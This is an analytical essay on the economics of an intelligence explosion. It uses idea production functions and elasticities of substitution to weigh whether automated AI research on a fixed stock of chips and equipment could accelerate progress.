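# Whether an intelligence explosion needs a large expansion of research capital, or can run mainly on cognitive labour

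## What the question asks and the growth model used to answer it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, so that each improvement speeds up the next. People who study the idea disagree about what it would require. AI systems may come to supply enormous amounts of the thinking that research needs, but research also needs computers to run experiments on, microscopes, pilot plants, and people to operate them. If the thinking multiplied a thousandfold within a few years while the equipment hardly grew, progress might become very fast, or it might pick up a little and stall. An equation that growth economists have used since the 1990s can produce either outcome, depending on the values put into it.

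The classic argument for an explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes that line to dispute it.

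Good's first step is hard to fault. If designing is thinking, a machine that thinks better than anyone also designs better than anyone. But better designs lead to an explosion only if research consists entirely of thinking, a premise Good did not state. Somebody has to build the new machine and run it to find out whether it works, and a designer learns a good deal from the designs that fail. Good (1962), in *The Scientist Speculates*, did consider what machines cost. He guessed that one with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, and that a small further percentage would buy a baby Newton. But that guess covers only the price of one finished machine, and leaves out any equipment that each round of research might use up.

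Cunningham and colleagues write that the explosion could fail to happen even with fully automated research, either because improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out or because the process runs short of some input other than thinking. They also distinguish an intelligence explosion from self-sustaining acceleration, though people often conflate the two. They use "intelligence explosion" strictly, to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which is a mathematical limit more than a forecast. Self-sustaining acceleration is a weaker condition, in which progress keeps speeding up even though no outside input grows. Most of the practical dispute is about this weaker condition, or about something weaker still, a burst of very fast progress that later fades.

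### Thinking and equipment in two kinds of research

Cognitive labour is the thinking that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. Research capital is the physical inputs, such as computers for experiments, laboratory equipment and pilot plants. What each includes varies a great deal by field.

In AI research, cognitive labour includes noticing that a training run is unstable, thinking of a change to the algorithm, writing the code, deciding how large a trial must be to be informative, and reading the results. The research capital is the processors that run the trial. AI research needs little other capital because the thing under study is a program.

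A chemist looking for a better battery electrolyte also reads, chooses compounds, plans a protocol and interprets the measurements. But she needs a sealed chamber for handling the materials, a spectrometer, and racks of test cells that charge and discharge for months. Later she needs a pilot plant to find out whether a reaction that works in a flask also works in a tank. She also needs technicians to mix the materials and assemble the cells. Their work is labour in the ordinary sense, but extra thinking does not supply it, so for this question it belongs with the equipment.

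*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses a National Science Foundation survey of American universities to give a rough idea of capital's share of research spending. Capital equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of direct research spending overall, about 6 per cent in science and engineering, 14 per cent in chemistry, and 15 per cent in physics and materials science. These low shares count only equipment and software, not buildings, reagents or technicians' wages. From data on computer vision research, the paper estimates that a competitive research sector built on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering. This suggests that AI research relies on equipment more heavily than most laboratory science does.

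Computing power complicates the division, because it does two jobs. Experimental compute tests research ideas, and it is capital in the plain sense. Inference compute runs models that already exist, and once those models can do research, running them produces cognitive labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write this down for an AI that is as good as a human researcher:

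L = human researchers + (A × inference compute) / c

Here A is the efficiency of the software and c is the computing power that one copy of the AI initially needs. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Experimental compute does not increase with A in their basic model, because it is measured by the number of processors, regardless of the software they run. So L can grow many times over while K, the research capital, stays fixed. This makes a software intelligence explosion conceivable, in which better software accelerates AI progress on a fixed stock of computers.

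Experiments and inference also compete for chips. If a laboratory moves chips from experiments to inference, it gains cognitive labour but has less compute for testing ideas. Moving them back has the opposite effect. Training models for release uses another share of the chips.

The potential supply of automated researchers is large. The 2025 revision of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) starts from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ computations a second. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia processors that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. The result depends mostly on the assumption about AI software, and nobody knows how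 much computing power a good automated researcher would need. Still, the calculation makes a thousandfold rise in L a reasonable case to examine.

### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research inputs and the level of technology already reached. The usual version goes back to the American economist Charles Jones in 1995:

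growth of A = α · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, or in AI research the efficiency of software. Its growth is a proportional rate, such as 3 per cent a year. R is research effort, which combines cognitive labour and research capital, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The argument depends on the two exponents.

The duplication parameter λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more research is done at the same time. If λ were 1, twice the effort would give twice the pace. It is normally below 1 because research groups unknowingly pursue the same idea and some steps have to wait for the results of others. With λ at 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double the pace. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

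The difficulty parameter β measures how quickly further progress becomes harder as the level of technology, A, rises. If β is 0.5, quadrupling A halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces. If β is zero, as in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, progress does not get harder, and a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same growth rate indefinitely.

Data collected since then count against it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found that effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Maintaining that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

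What these data pin down is mainly the ratio λ/β. For A to grow at a steady rate, the rise in R^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β) exactly, which gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

Trammell and Korinek take from Bloom and colleagues a ratio of about one third for the American economy as a whole. At that ratio, research effort has to rise eightfold for every doubling of technology just to keep the growth rate constant. For semiconductors they put the ratio at about 5, because the chip research workforce grew only a fifth as fast as the efficiency of chips. Each doubling then requires only about 15 per cent more effort. Chip designers also benefited from advances in other industries, which would make 5 too high. Even so, the ratio varies widely between fields, so we can't infer how much harder ideas get to find in any one field from the general finding that they get harder to find.

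The data can also be interpreted differently. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas*, a post on the Progress Forum, compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel without going faster, and treats diminishing returns as only one possible explanation. Work by Ekerdt and Wu, which Trammell and Korinek discuss, finds that the average ability of researchers fell as research drew in a larger share of the population. Adjusting for this decline raises the ratio from about one third to about three fifths. Some growth theorists put both λ and β near zero. They argue that extra researchers add almost nothing because experiments have to be done one after another. In that case, research by AI systems would speed up growth only to a fixed limit, however many systems there were.

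All these estimates describe research by people, and the values might be more favourable for AI researchers. People exchange ideas slowly, through speech and writing, whereas a large AI system might coordinate its work with less duplication, which would mean a higher λ. It might also search combinations of ideas too large for one person to hold in mind, which would lower β. A laboratory could also run many copies of its best model, while a growing human workforce has to recruit less able researchers. Trammell and Korinek raise all three possibilities but don't claim to know how large the effects would be.

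Measurement is the weaker part of this literature. Erdil and colleagues warn that a study that counts only researchers can miss improvements in scientific equipment or, in software, growth in the computing power used for experiments. It can then credit researchers with progress that the equipment helped produce. In many of the datasets they examined, no measure of research input predicted progress significantly better than assuming that input has no effect. The equation is a sensible way to organise the argument, but it is unreliable for forecasting, especially where R combines two inputs that have historically grown together.

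### How far thinking can replace equipment

The next step is to split R into its inputs. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input replaces another. Economists often estimate it from firms' purchases. For example, if researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, and laboratories respond by using 2 per cent more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

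In AI research, σ may be high because a good researcher wastes fewer experiments. Researchers can think more about which trials to run, and a well-chosen small trial may stand in for a large one. However, they eventually have to test their ideas, and some effects appear only at a scale that needs a lot of computing power, which suggests a low σ. Whitfill and Wu set out both arguments before trying to measure σ from AI companies' spending.

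The function that most of these authors use has a constant elasticity of substitution, CES for short:

R = [s · K^ρ + (1 − s) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K and L both start at 1, so R does too. The number s is the capital share, the part of research spending that goes to capital at the start, provided that laboratories buy the cheapest mix of inputs. At σ = 1 the formula has no direct value, but as σ approaches 1 it turns into the Cobb–Douglas function:

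R = K^s · L^(1−s)

In this case, adding more of one input always helps, but each addition helps less than the last. Besiroglu and colleagues model the economy with a function of this type.

Now hold K fixed and let L grow. Since K stays at 1,

R = [s + (1 − s) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. The bracket falls towards s, and R rises towards

highest possible R = s^(1/ρ) = (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ))

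This is a ceiling that depends on the capital share and σ, but not on L. Past a certain point, another million AI researchers add almost nothing, because the equipment is already being used as fully as good thinking allows. If σ is 1 or higher, there is no ceiling.

How much this matters depends on how far σ lies below 1. The table uses an illustrative capital share of 0.3 and holds K constant.

| σ | R after a tenfold rise in L | R after a thousandfold rise in L | Ceiling on R |
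|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 | 503 | none |
| 1 | 5.0 | 126 | none |
| 0.8 | 4.3 | 31 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

At σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, a thousand times as much cognitive labour raises research effort R about 126 times. At σ = 0.8 it raises R about 31 times, and at σ = 0.5 only 3.3 times, already within half a per cent of the ceiling. The pace of progress rises by less than R does, because λ still applies. If λ is 0.5, growth is at first about 11 times faster at σ = 1, 5.5 times faster at σ = 0.8 and 1.8 times faster at σ = 0.5.

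The answer therefore depends on the value of σ, not just on whether thinking and equipment are complements. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling is more than 50,000 times the starting value, too high to matter for any forecast of the coming decades. At σ = 0.5, the result would be a faster version of ordinary progress. It is hard to tell values of σ apart using past evidence, as the tenfold column shows. After a tenfold rise in L, the results for σ = 0.8 and σ = 1 differ by less than a fifth, a gap that messy data on a handful of companies could easily hide. After a thousandfold rise, they differ by a factor of four.

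The ceiling on R also depends on the capital share, s. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1/s, so R could rise nearly sevenfold with a share of 0.15, the figure for university physics, but only 3.3-fold with a share of 0.3. A field that spends little on equipment today can therefore grow more before equipment holds it back. This helps laboratory science, but less than its measured share suggests, because the accounts leave out so much. The value of σ may also be lower in a laboratory than in a computer cluster.

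The CES function also assumes that σ stays the same no matter how lopsided the mix of inputs becomes. Nobody has observed research with a thousand times as much thinking per machine as today, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that elasticities may well change as the mix shifts. They might fall as ways to save on experiments run out.

Near its ceiling, R stops rising while A^(−β) keeps falling, so progress slows again unless β is zero or negative. Doubling the equipment, K, doubles this ceiling. A forecast of fast progress can therefore be based on a σ near or above 1, or on fast capital growth.

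The dispute has three main positions. Some people think cognitive labour is enough, at least for a very large acceleration. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, though more slowly in fields with expensive or lengthy experiments. Others think the amount of research capital determines how fast research can go. A third group expects the capital to grow during the explosion, as AI raises output and helps to build more chips, laboratories and factories. Each position needs testing for both AI research, where the capital is mostly computing power, and technology in general, where it is mostly physical equipment.

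## The case that automated researchers can improve AI on a fixed stock of computers

The most detailed defence of the view that cognitive labour is enough concerns AI research, which doesn't require pilot plants. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often doubt that AI systems could design and manufacture better chips fast enough to sustain it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, avoid this objection by assuming that the number and quality of chips never rise. They argue that AI progress could plausibly still accelerate through better software alone. They define software as everything except the hardware: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, prompts, and the programs that let a model use tools.

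Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) is a forerunner of this argument. Its model covered a wider process, in which AI gradually took over research tasks while companies spent more on chips and chip research continued. Davidson also discussed the case where only software improves, which he called a "software-only singularity".

### How the feedback loop works

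Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that a company with enough chips to train such a model could then use those chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years many millions. If each copy matched a top researcher, the company would have far more cognitive labour than the whole field has now. However, the first systems to match human experts may need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of a person's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect better software to reduce the computing needed soon afterwards. They guess that software efficiency, which had been doubling about every six months, would then double every month or two.

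They use a toy example to show what determines whether the pace would keep rising after that. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers need a month and a half, and each later doubling is quicker still if the work keeps growing at that rate. The workforce doubles each time, so progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

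The idea production function gives the same result. Suppose for now that research consists only of cognitive labour, so R = L. On a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A once AI systems do all the research. Substituting A for R gives

growth of A = constant × A^λ × A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore rises with A if λ is larger than β, and falls if it is smaller. Eth and Davidson express the condition through the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In this model r = λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and the time needed for a doubling changes by the inverse of that:

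next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

The table works this out for λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 30 days.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Length of the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 5 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 days |
| 1 | 1 | 30 days |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 60 days |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 98 days |

At r = 1.2 each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before, and at r = 0.8 about 19 per cent more. The doubling times at r = 1.2 add up to only about nine months, after which A would be infinite. Real software has limits, so r would have to fall before then. When r is below 1, progress slows but can still be fast at first. At r = 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson compare to the recent yearly improvement from software and hardware together.

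### Estimating r from past research

The value of r can already be estimated from past progress, because human researchers have been improving software for decades. The estimate that Eth and Davidson rely on most comes from computer vision, where the efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI measured research input by counting the people who wrote papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Their central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4.

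The same group's central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problems. They estimate 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimisation, and 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data rather than in computing power. Eth and Davidson add a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general. They get it by dividing a median improvement of 28 per cent a year by the growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

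These figures leave out improvements that developers make after training, and they don't fully count new capabilities. Eth and Davidson think that correcting each omission could as much as double r, and arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4. But growing experimental compute helped produce some of the progress that these figures attribute to researchers. With hardware held constant, they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, which allows for either a fizzle or an explosion.

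Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, go through the corrections one at a time.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Developers make further gains after training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
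| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter for the loss of growing experimental compute. They argue that the most informative experiments use about as much computing power as the largest models. Those models grew along with the supply of chips, so laboratories could never run many more such experiments than before, yet software kept improving. The next deduction accounts for easy discoveries that became possible each time researchers got bigger machines. OpenAI had measured efficiency at one fixed level of image recognition and found that it doubled every 16 months instead of every nine, so Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16.

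These two deductions together divide r by about 2.4, which may be too little under Eth and Davidson's own model, in which half of software progress comes from cognitive labour and half from experimental compute. If compute grew as fast as research effort, an estimate of r that counts only researchers is too high by a factor of two, and if compute grew twice as fast, by a factor of three. Eth and Davidson estimate that compute for training the largest models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, or two doublings a year, while the computer vision figures imply that research effort doubled roughly once a year. If experimental compute grew like training compute, the right divisor would be about three, and the final value of r would be about 0.9 instead of 1.2. Training compute for the largest models is a doubtful guide to what vision researchers had for their experiments, so 0.9 is no firmer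 than 1.2, but a modest change in one correction is enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown.

Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty by letting r start anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 60 per cent that it starts above 1. Even that may be too confident, given how weak Erdil and colleagues found the data to be. Other researchers revisited the estimate with new calibrations in 2026.

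### The time it takes to train a new model

In the growth model, every improvement takes effect at once. In practice, a new training algorithm helps only after someone has trained a model with it, and a training run at the leading companies took about three months in early 2025. If each generation of AI researchers takes three months to train, doubling times can't shrink to a few days.

Eth and Davidson reply that training runs can get shorter as software improves. If an algorithm halves the computing power needed for training, a company can train either a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. It could use some of its gains to shorten training. It could also concentrate on improvements that need no new training run, such as better prompts, better tools, and more efficient ways of running the model.

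A software gain used to shorten training runs cannot also be used to train a more capable model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, starts from a case in which software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the training time as well takes one more doubling, so the pace doubles after six. The acceleration takes about a fifth longer but does not stop. In a more extreme case, where one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace, it takes two, so retraining slows the fastest scenarios most. The calculation assumes that a company can spread a training run over more chips at once. If it can't, the delay is longer.

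The result also depends on how suddenly automation arrives. Forethought simulated a case in which AI takes over the research while training runs still last 100 days. An explosion that would otherwise have taken about five months took about sixteen, or about ten when runs initially lasted 30 days. An explosion within ten months is therefore unlikely unless companies have already shortened their training runs or can make large gains without retraining.

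A shortage of data could cause a similar delay. Developers have trained AI systems on text, demonstrations and software made by people, and no such stock exists for abilities beyond the human level. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* says that AI systems would have to produce better data than any that exists, which would slow progress. But reinforcement learning already yields some data of better than human quality, so the shortage need not stop progress.

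### How much progress might fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that a software intelligence explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it compresses more than ten. They measure progress in years at the recent pace, which came from software and computing power together. They assume that software accounted for half of that pace, so three years of AI progress from software alone equal six years of software progress at the recent pace. Three years of overall AI progress took the field from GPT-2, which produced barely coherent text, to the first ChatGPT.

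The simulation begins when AI replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies cognitive labour by 900. Davidson and Houlden draw the initial speed-up of software progress from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers interviewed for an earlier study gave answers that imply a speed-up of about 10 when asked for the total, and about 28 when asked about each source of gain separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements.

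This input alone can almost reproduce the headline figures. If the pace jumped once and then stayed constant, three years of AI progress in one year would need a sixfold speed-up, and ten years of progress would need a twentyfold one. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, those speed-ups have probabilities of 60 and 17 per cent. The full simulation gives 57 and 18 per cent for the same amounts of progress. Over a year, the runs in which feedback accelerates progress roughly offset those in which progress fades. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. The simulation gives a 41 per cent chance of three years' progress within four months, about twice the chance at a constant pace.

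The acceleration is slight at the median values. The formula for doubling times used λ = 1 and left out experimental compute. Davidson and Houlden put λ at 0.6 and give cognitive labour half the weight in research, so an exponent of 0.3 replaces λ. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, so it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits. The median case is therefore a large jump in pace, a little further acceleration and then a long slowdown. The more dramatic outcomes require both a high r and distant limits.

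Estimates of those limits start from human learning. At 10¹⁵ computations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ in thirty years. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes about 10²⁸, so matching human efficiency would be a ten-thousandfold improvement, give or take a factor of a hundred. They think software could then go well beyond the brain, because people spend only part of their time learning what their work requires, often from poor material, and evolution had to build the brain from slow cells. They add 4 to 10 powers of ten for these human limitations, for a total of 6 to 16. Each power of ten equals about one year of recent progress.

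Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, had used the same comparison with a larger training run and estimated about 13 powers of ten, with a range of 9 to 17. Both totals involve a lot of guesswork, as Davidson and Houlden say of theirs. The largest historical gain Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. Even the low end of their range is ten thousand times larger than that.

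Davidson and Houlden also ran the simulation with retraining and with a gradual build-up of AI assistance, and the broad conclusion held in both versions. This is somewhat reassuring about the model's structure, but both versions keep the original assumption about how labour and compute combine.

### What the argument assumes about experiments

Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution σ at 1, with equal weights for cognitive labour and experimental compute:

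R = K^0.5 × L^0.5

This is the Cobb–Douglas case, so R has no ceiling even though K stays fixed. Having thirty times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of about 2.8, after the discount for duplicated work. Having them think thirty times as fast multiplies that by about 5.5, since the discount doesn't apply to speed. The combined speed-up is about 15, which is one of the estimates behind the median of 8.

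With σ at 0.5 and the same equal weights, the ceiling on R would be only twice its starting value. Nine hundred times as much thinking could at most double the pace of progress, which is the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. After that, progress would slow down even if r, estimated from years in which the numbers of researchers and computers grew together, was above 1. Davidson has replied at length to critics who raise this objection.

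Eth and Davidson argue that a fixed number of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability. Research capital would in effect grow with A, without anyone buying more chips. Eth and Davidson concede that this works only while such experiments remain informative. Once the best models are far more capable, researchers may learn little about improving them from experiments on older ones, and the useful experiments may again need a large share of the chips. OpenAI did predict some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But it was predicting how a known method would behave at a larger scale, and automated researchers would also have to judge new methods that nobody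 had yet tried at that scale.

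## The case that cognitive labour can bring a century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the argument from software to technology in general. They expect abundant cognitive labour to speed up technological progress at least tenfold. They call such a large and sustained increase a technology explosion, and their benchmark is a century of progress in a decade. The decade begins soon after AI systems together match the research effort of all human researchers.

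### What a century in a decade requires

The model is the idea production function with a duplication parameter λ of 0.75 and a difficulty parameter β of 2.4:

growth of A = α · R^0.75 · A^(−2.4)

Both values come from Bloom and colleagues, who assumed the first and estimated the second from American data for 1930 to 2015. With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as much research effort makes progress about thirty times as fast. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, so technology grows by

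(0.75 / 2.4) × 4% = 1.25% a year

At that rate, A rises about 3.5-fold in a century. To get the same rise in ten years, progress has to run at ten times its usual pace, and MacAskill and Moorhouse work out the effort this takes in two steps. First, R^0.75 has to rise tenfold, so R has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. Second, ideas get harder to find ten times as fast as before, so research effort has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 per cent just to hold the new pace. Over the decade this gives

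21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

The figure is somewhat low, because the calculation adds the 40 per cent only once a year. Once A has risen 3.5-fold, a given effort produces only a twentieth of the growth it did at the start. A tenfold pace at that point takes (10 × 20)^(1/0.75), or nearly 1,200 times the original effort. Nor would effort really jump 21.5-fold overnight. If it climbs steadily from its starting level, the early years contribute little and the later ones have to make up for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the steady growth required at about 100 per cent a year, roughly a thousandfold over the decade. The equation can also be solved exactly, with A and R both starting at 1:

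A^2.4 after ten years = 1 + 0.03 × (integral of R^0.75 over the decade)

The exact requirement is growth of about 120 per cent a year, or 2,700-fold in total. The choice of λ changes the figure of 620 by a similar amount. If λ is 0.5 and the ratio λ/β is unchanged, the figure rises to about 2,900. If λ is 1, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think may be closer to the truth for AI researchers, it falls to about 290.

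None of this matters much if the supply of cognitive labour grows as they expect. They estimate that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year in early 2025, because models were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year and inference compute was growing about 2.5-fold. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and that better software does not set off a feedback loop. Algorithmic efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and inference compute doubles every year, so AI research effort grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade. (The paper later gives ten-billion-fold for its conservative projection, but the figures in its table multiply to ten million.) In the aggressive scenario, which includes a software feedback loop, research effort grows a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

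MacAskill and Moorhouse find that if R rises ten-million-fold, technology improves about fiftyfold in the decade, which is more than 300 years of ordinary progress. The exact solution gives about 280 years. Both figures are well above the required century, so MacAskill and Moorhouse do not need precise values for λ and β.

The conservative scenario includes a thousandfold expansion of the computers that run AI researchers. Those computers supply cognitive labour, but somebody has to build and power them. Without the expansion, AI research effort would rise ten-thousand-fold, and the same equation would give about 125 years of progress. So at this stage of the argument, a fixed stock of computers is still enough for a century of progress in a decade.

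### The correction for physical inputs

So far R has consisted of thinking alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this is too simple, and correct for it with a Cobb–Douglas function in which K includes manual work as well as equipment:

R = L^0.7 · K^0.3

The 0.7 is roughly the share of American research spending that goes to labour, according to the National Science Foundation. With K fixed, a tenfold pace now requires cognitive labour to rise by

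10^(1/(0.7 × 0.75)) ≈ 80

This is about 3.7 times the earlier 21.5. To hold the pace, cognitive labour also has to grow 1/0.7 times as fast as before, or about 57 per cent a year instead of 40, because each percentage point of growth in L now adds only 0.7 of a point to growth in R.

A 620-fold rise in R requires 620^(1/0.7), or nearly 10,000, times as much cognitive labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar figure in their main text by multiplying a thousandfold requirement by ten to account for physical obstacles. The conservative scenario still supplies a thousand times that amount. With their correction and K fixed throughout, the equation gives about 170 years of progress in the decade, down from 280.

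The exact value of cognitive labour's share hardly affects this. If the share were 0.4 instead of 0.7, a ten-million-fold rise in L would still raise R 620-fold. Holding computers fixed has a larger effect. If inference compute and the laboratories both stop growing, the decade contains about 72 years of progress. Even on these favourable assumptions, the full century therefore depends on people continuing to build computers.

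### Why physical limits might not bind

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not, and they give three reasons to think physical obstacles would not prevent it.

Their first reason is that overall progress is an average over fields. They argue that even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology might supply a century's worth of progress. Fields that depend on experiments could also advance through theory, new analysis of old data, and simulation.

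The average rate of progress is hard to raise tenfold if only some fields speed up. If fields with a fifth of the weight accelerate and the rest carry on as now, the fast fields have to move 46 times as fast as today for ten years. Their weight would probably shrink as well. When a product becomes very cheap and people don't want much more of it, they spend a smaller part of their income on it, so further improvements add less to the average. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this in a footnote, and elsewhere give the example of American farming, which became so productive that it now accounts for less than 1 per cent of national output.

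The progress they describe also differs from the progress they model. In the prose, technological progress includes scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances, so a century of new mathematics counts in full. In the equation, A is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Many new theorems would raise productivity little unless somebody turned them into better products and processes, which usually means building and testing things. The first reason is therefore much more convincing for knowledge than for economic productivity.

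The second reason is that abundant cognitive labour allows better use of equipment. If laboratory time is scarce, it becomes worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the most informative experiment and learning everything possible from the data. This is plausible, and later sections examine how far simulation and better planning can go in actual laboratories. But σ already measures how far extra thinking can get more out of the same equipment, so this argument is a reason to expect a high σ. Adding it to a calculation that already assumes σ = 1 would be double counting.

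MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention under this heading that scarcity would encourage people to buy more equipment, move workers into running experiments, and eventually automate the experiments with robots. Each of these responses increases K, so they support the view that capital expands during the process.

Their third reason is that AI researchers would have advantages over people. Developers can train AI systems solely for science, which the human brain did not evolve to do. An AI researcher could spend the equivalent of a million years studying a branch of mathematics that is five years old, or know many fields well enough to apply ideas from one to another. They cite general relativity as an example of what thought can achieve with little new data, since Einstein developed it through mathematics, long concentration and thought experiments.

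How much this advantage helps depends on whether it raises L or K. A brilliant AI researcher who does the work of a thousand ordinary ones raises L, which was already abundant. If brilliance also lets a laboratory learn from one experiment what used to take a hundred, K rises too, because the laboratory in effect has a hundred times the equipment. The advantages the paper lists are mostly speed, breadth and concentration, which raise L. Einstein's case is closer to an increase in K, although his theory still had to be checked against observations.

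### The same model with σ below 1

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that capital complements labour in research. That implies a σ below 1, but their formula sets it at exactly 1, and they do not report what happens at lower values. The calculation below keeps their λ, β and physical share of 0.3 and replaces only the Cobb–Douglas function with the CES function. With K fixed, R then has the ceiling

highest possible R = (1/0.3)^(σ/(1−σ))

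A tenfold pace requires R to rise 21.5-fold. Setting the ceiling equal to 21.5 and taking logarithms gives

σ/(1−σ) = ln 21.5 / ln(1/0.3) = 3.07 / 1.20 = 2.55, so σ = 0.72

For the full 620-fold rise,

σ/(1−σ) = ln 620 / ln(1/0.3) = 6.43 / 1.20 = 5.34, so σ = 0.84

If σ is below about 0.72, progress on fixed capital can never reach ten times its present pace. Between 0.72 and 0.84 it can reach that pace, but increasing difficulty slows it before a century of progress has accumulated along the path that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. If the whole increase in effort came on the first day, a 254-fold rise would be enough, and the upper threshold would be 0.82. If the share of physical capital (K) were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the two thresholds would rise to about 0.82 and 0.90.

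The ceilings assume unlimited cognitive labour. The next table uses the conservative scenario, where L grows steadily to ten million times its starting level and K stays constant. The last column converts the rise in A into years of progress at the ordinary rate of 1.25 per cent.

| σ | R at the end of the decade | Years of ordinary progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79,000 | 171 |
| 0.9 | 2,600 | 109 |
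| 0.8 | 105 | 59 |
| 0.7 | 17 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 18 |

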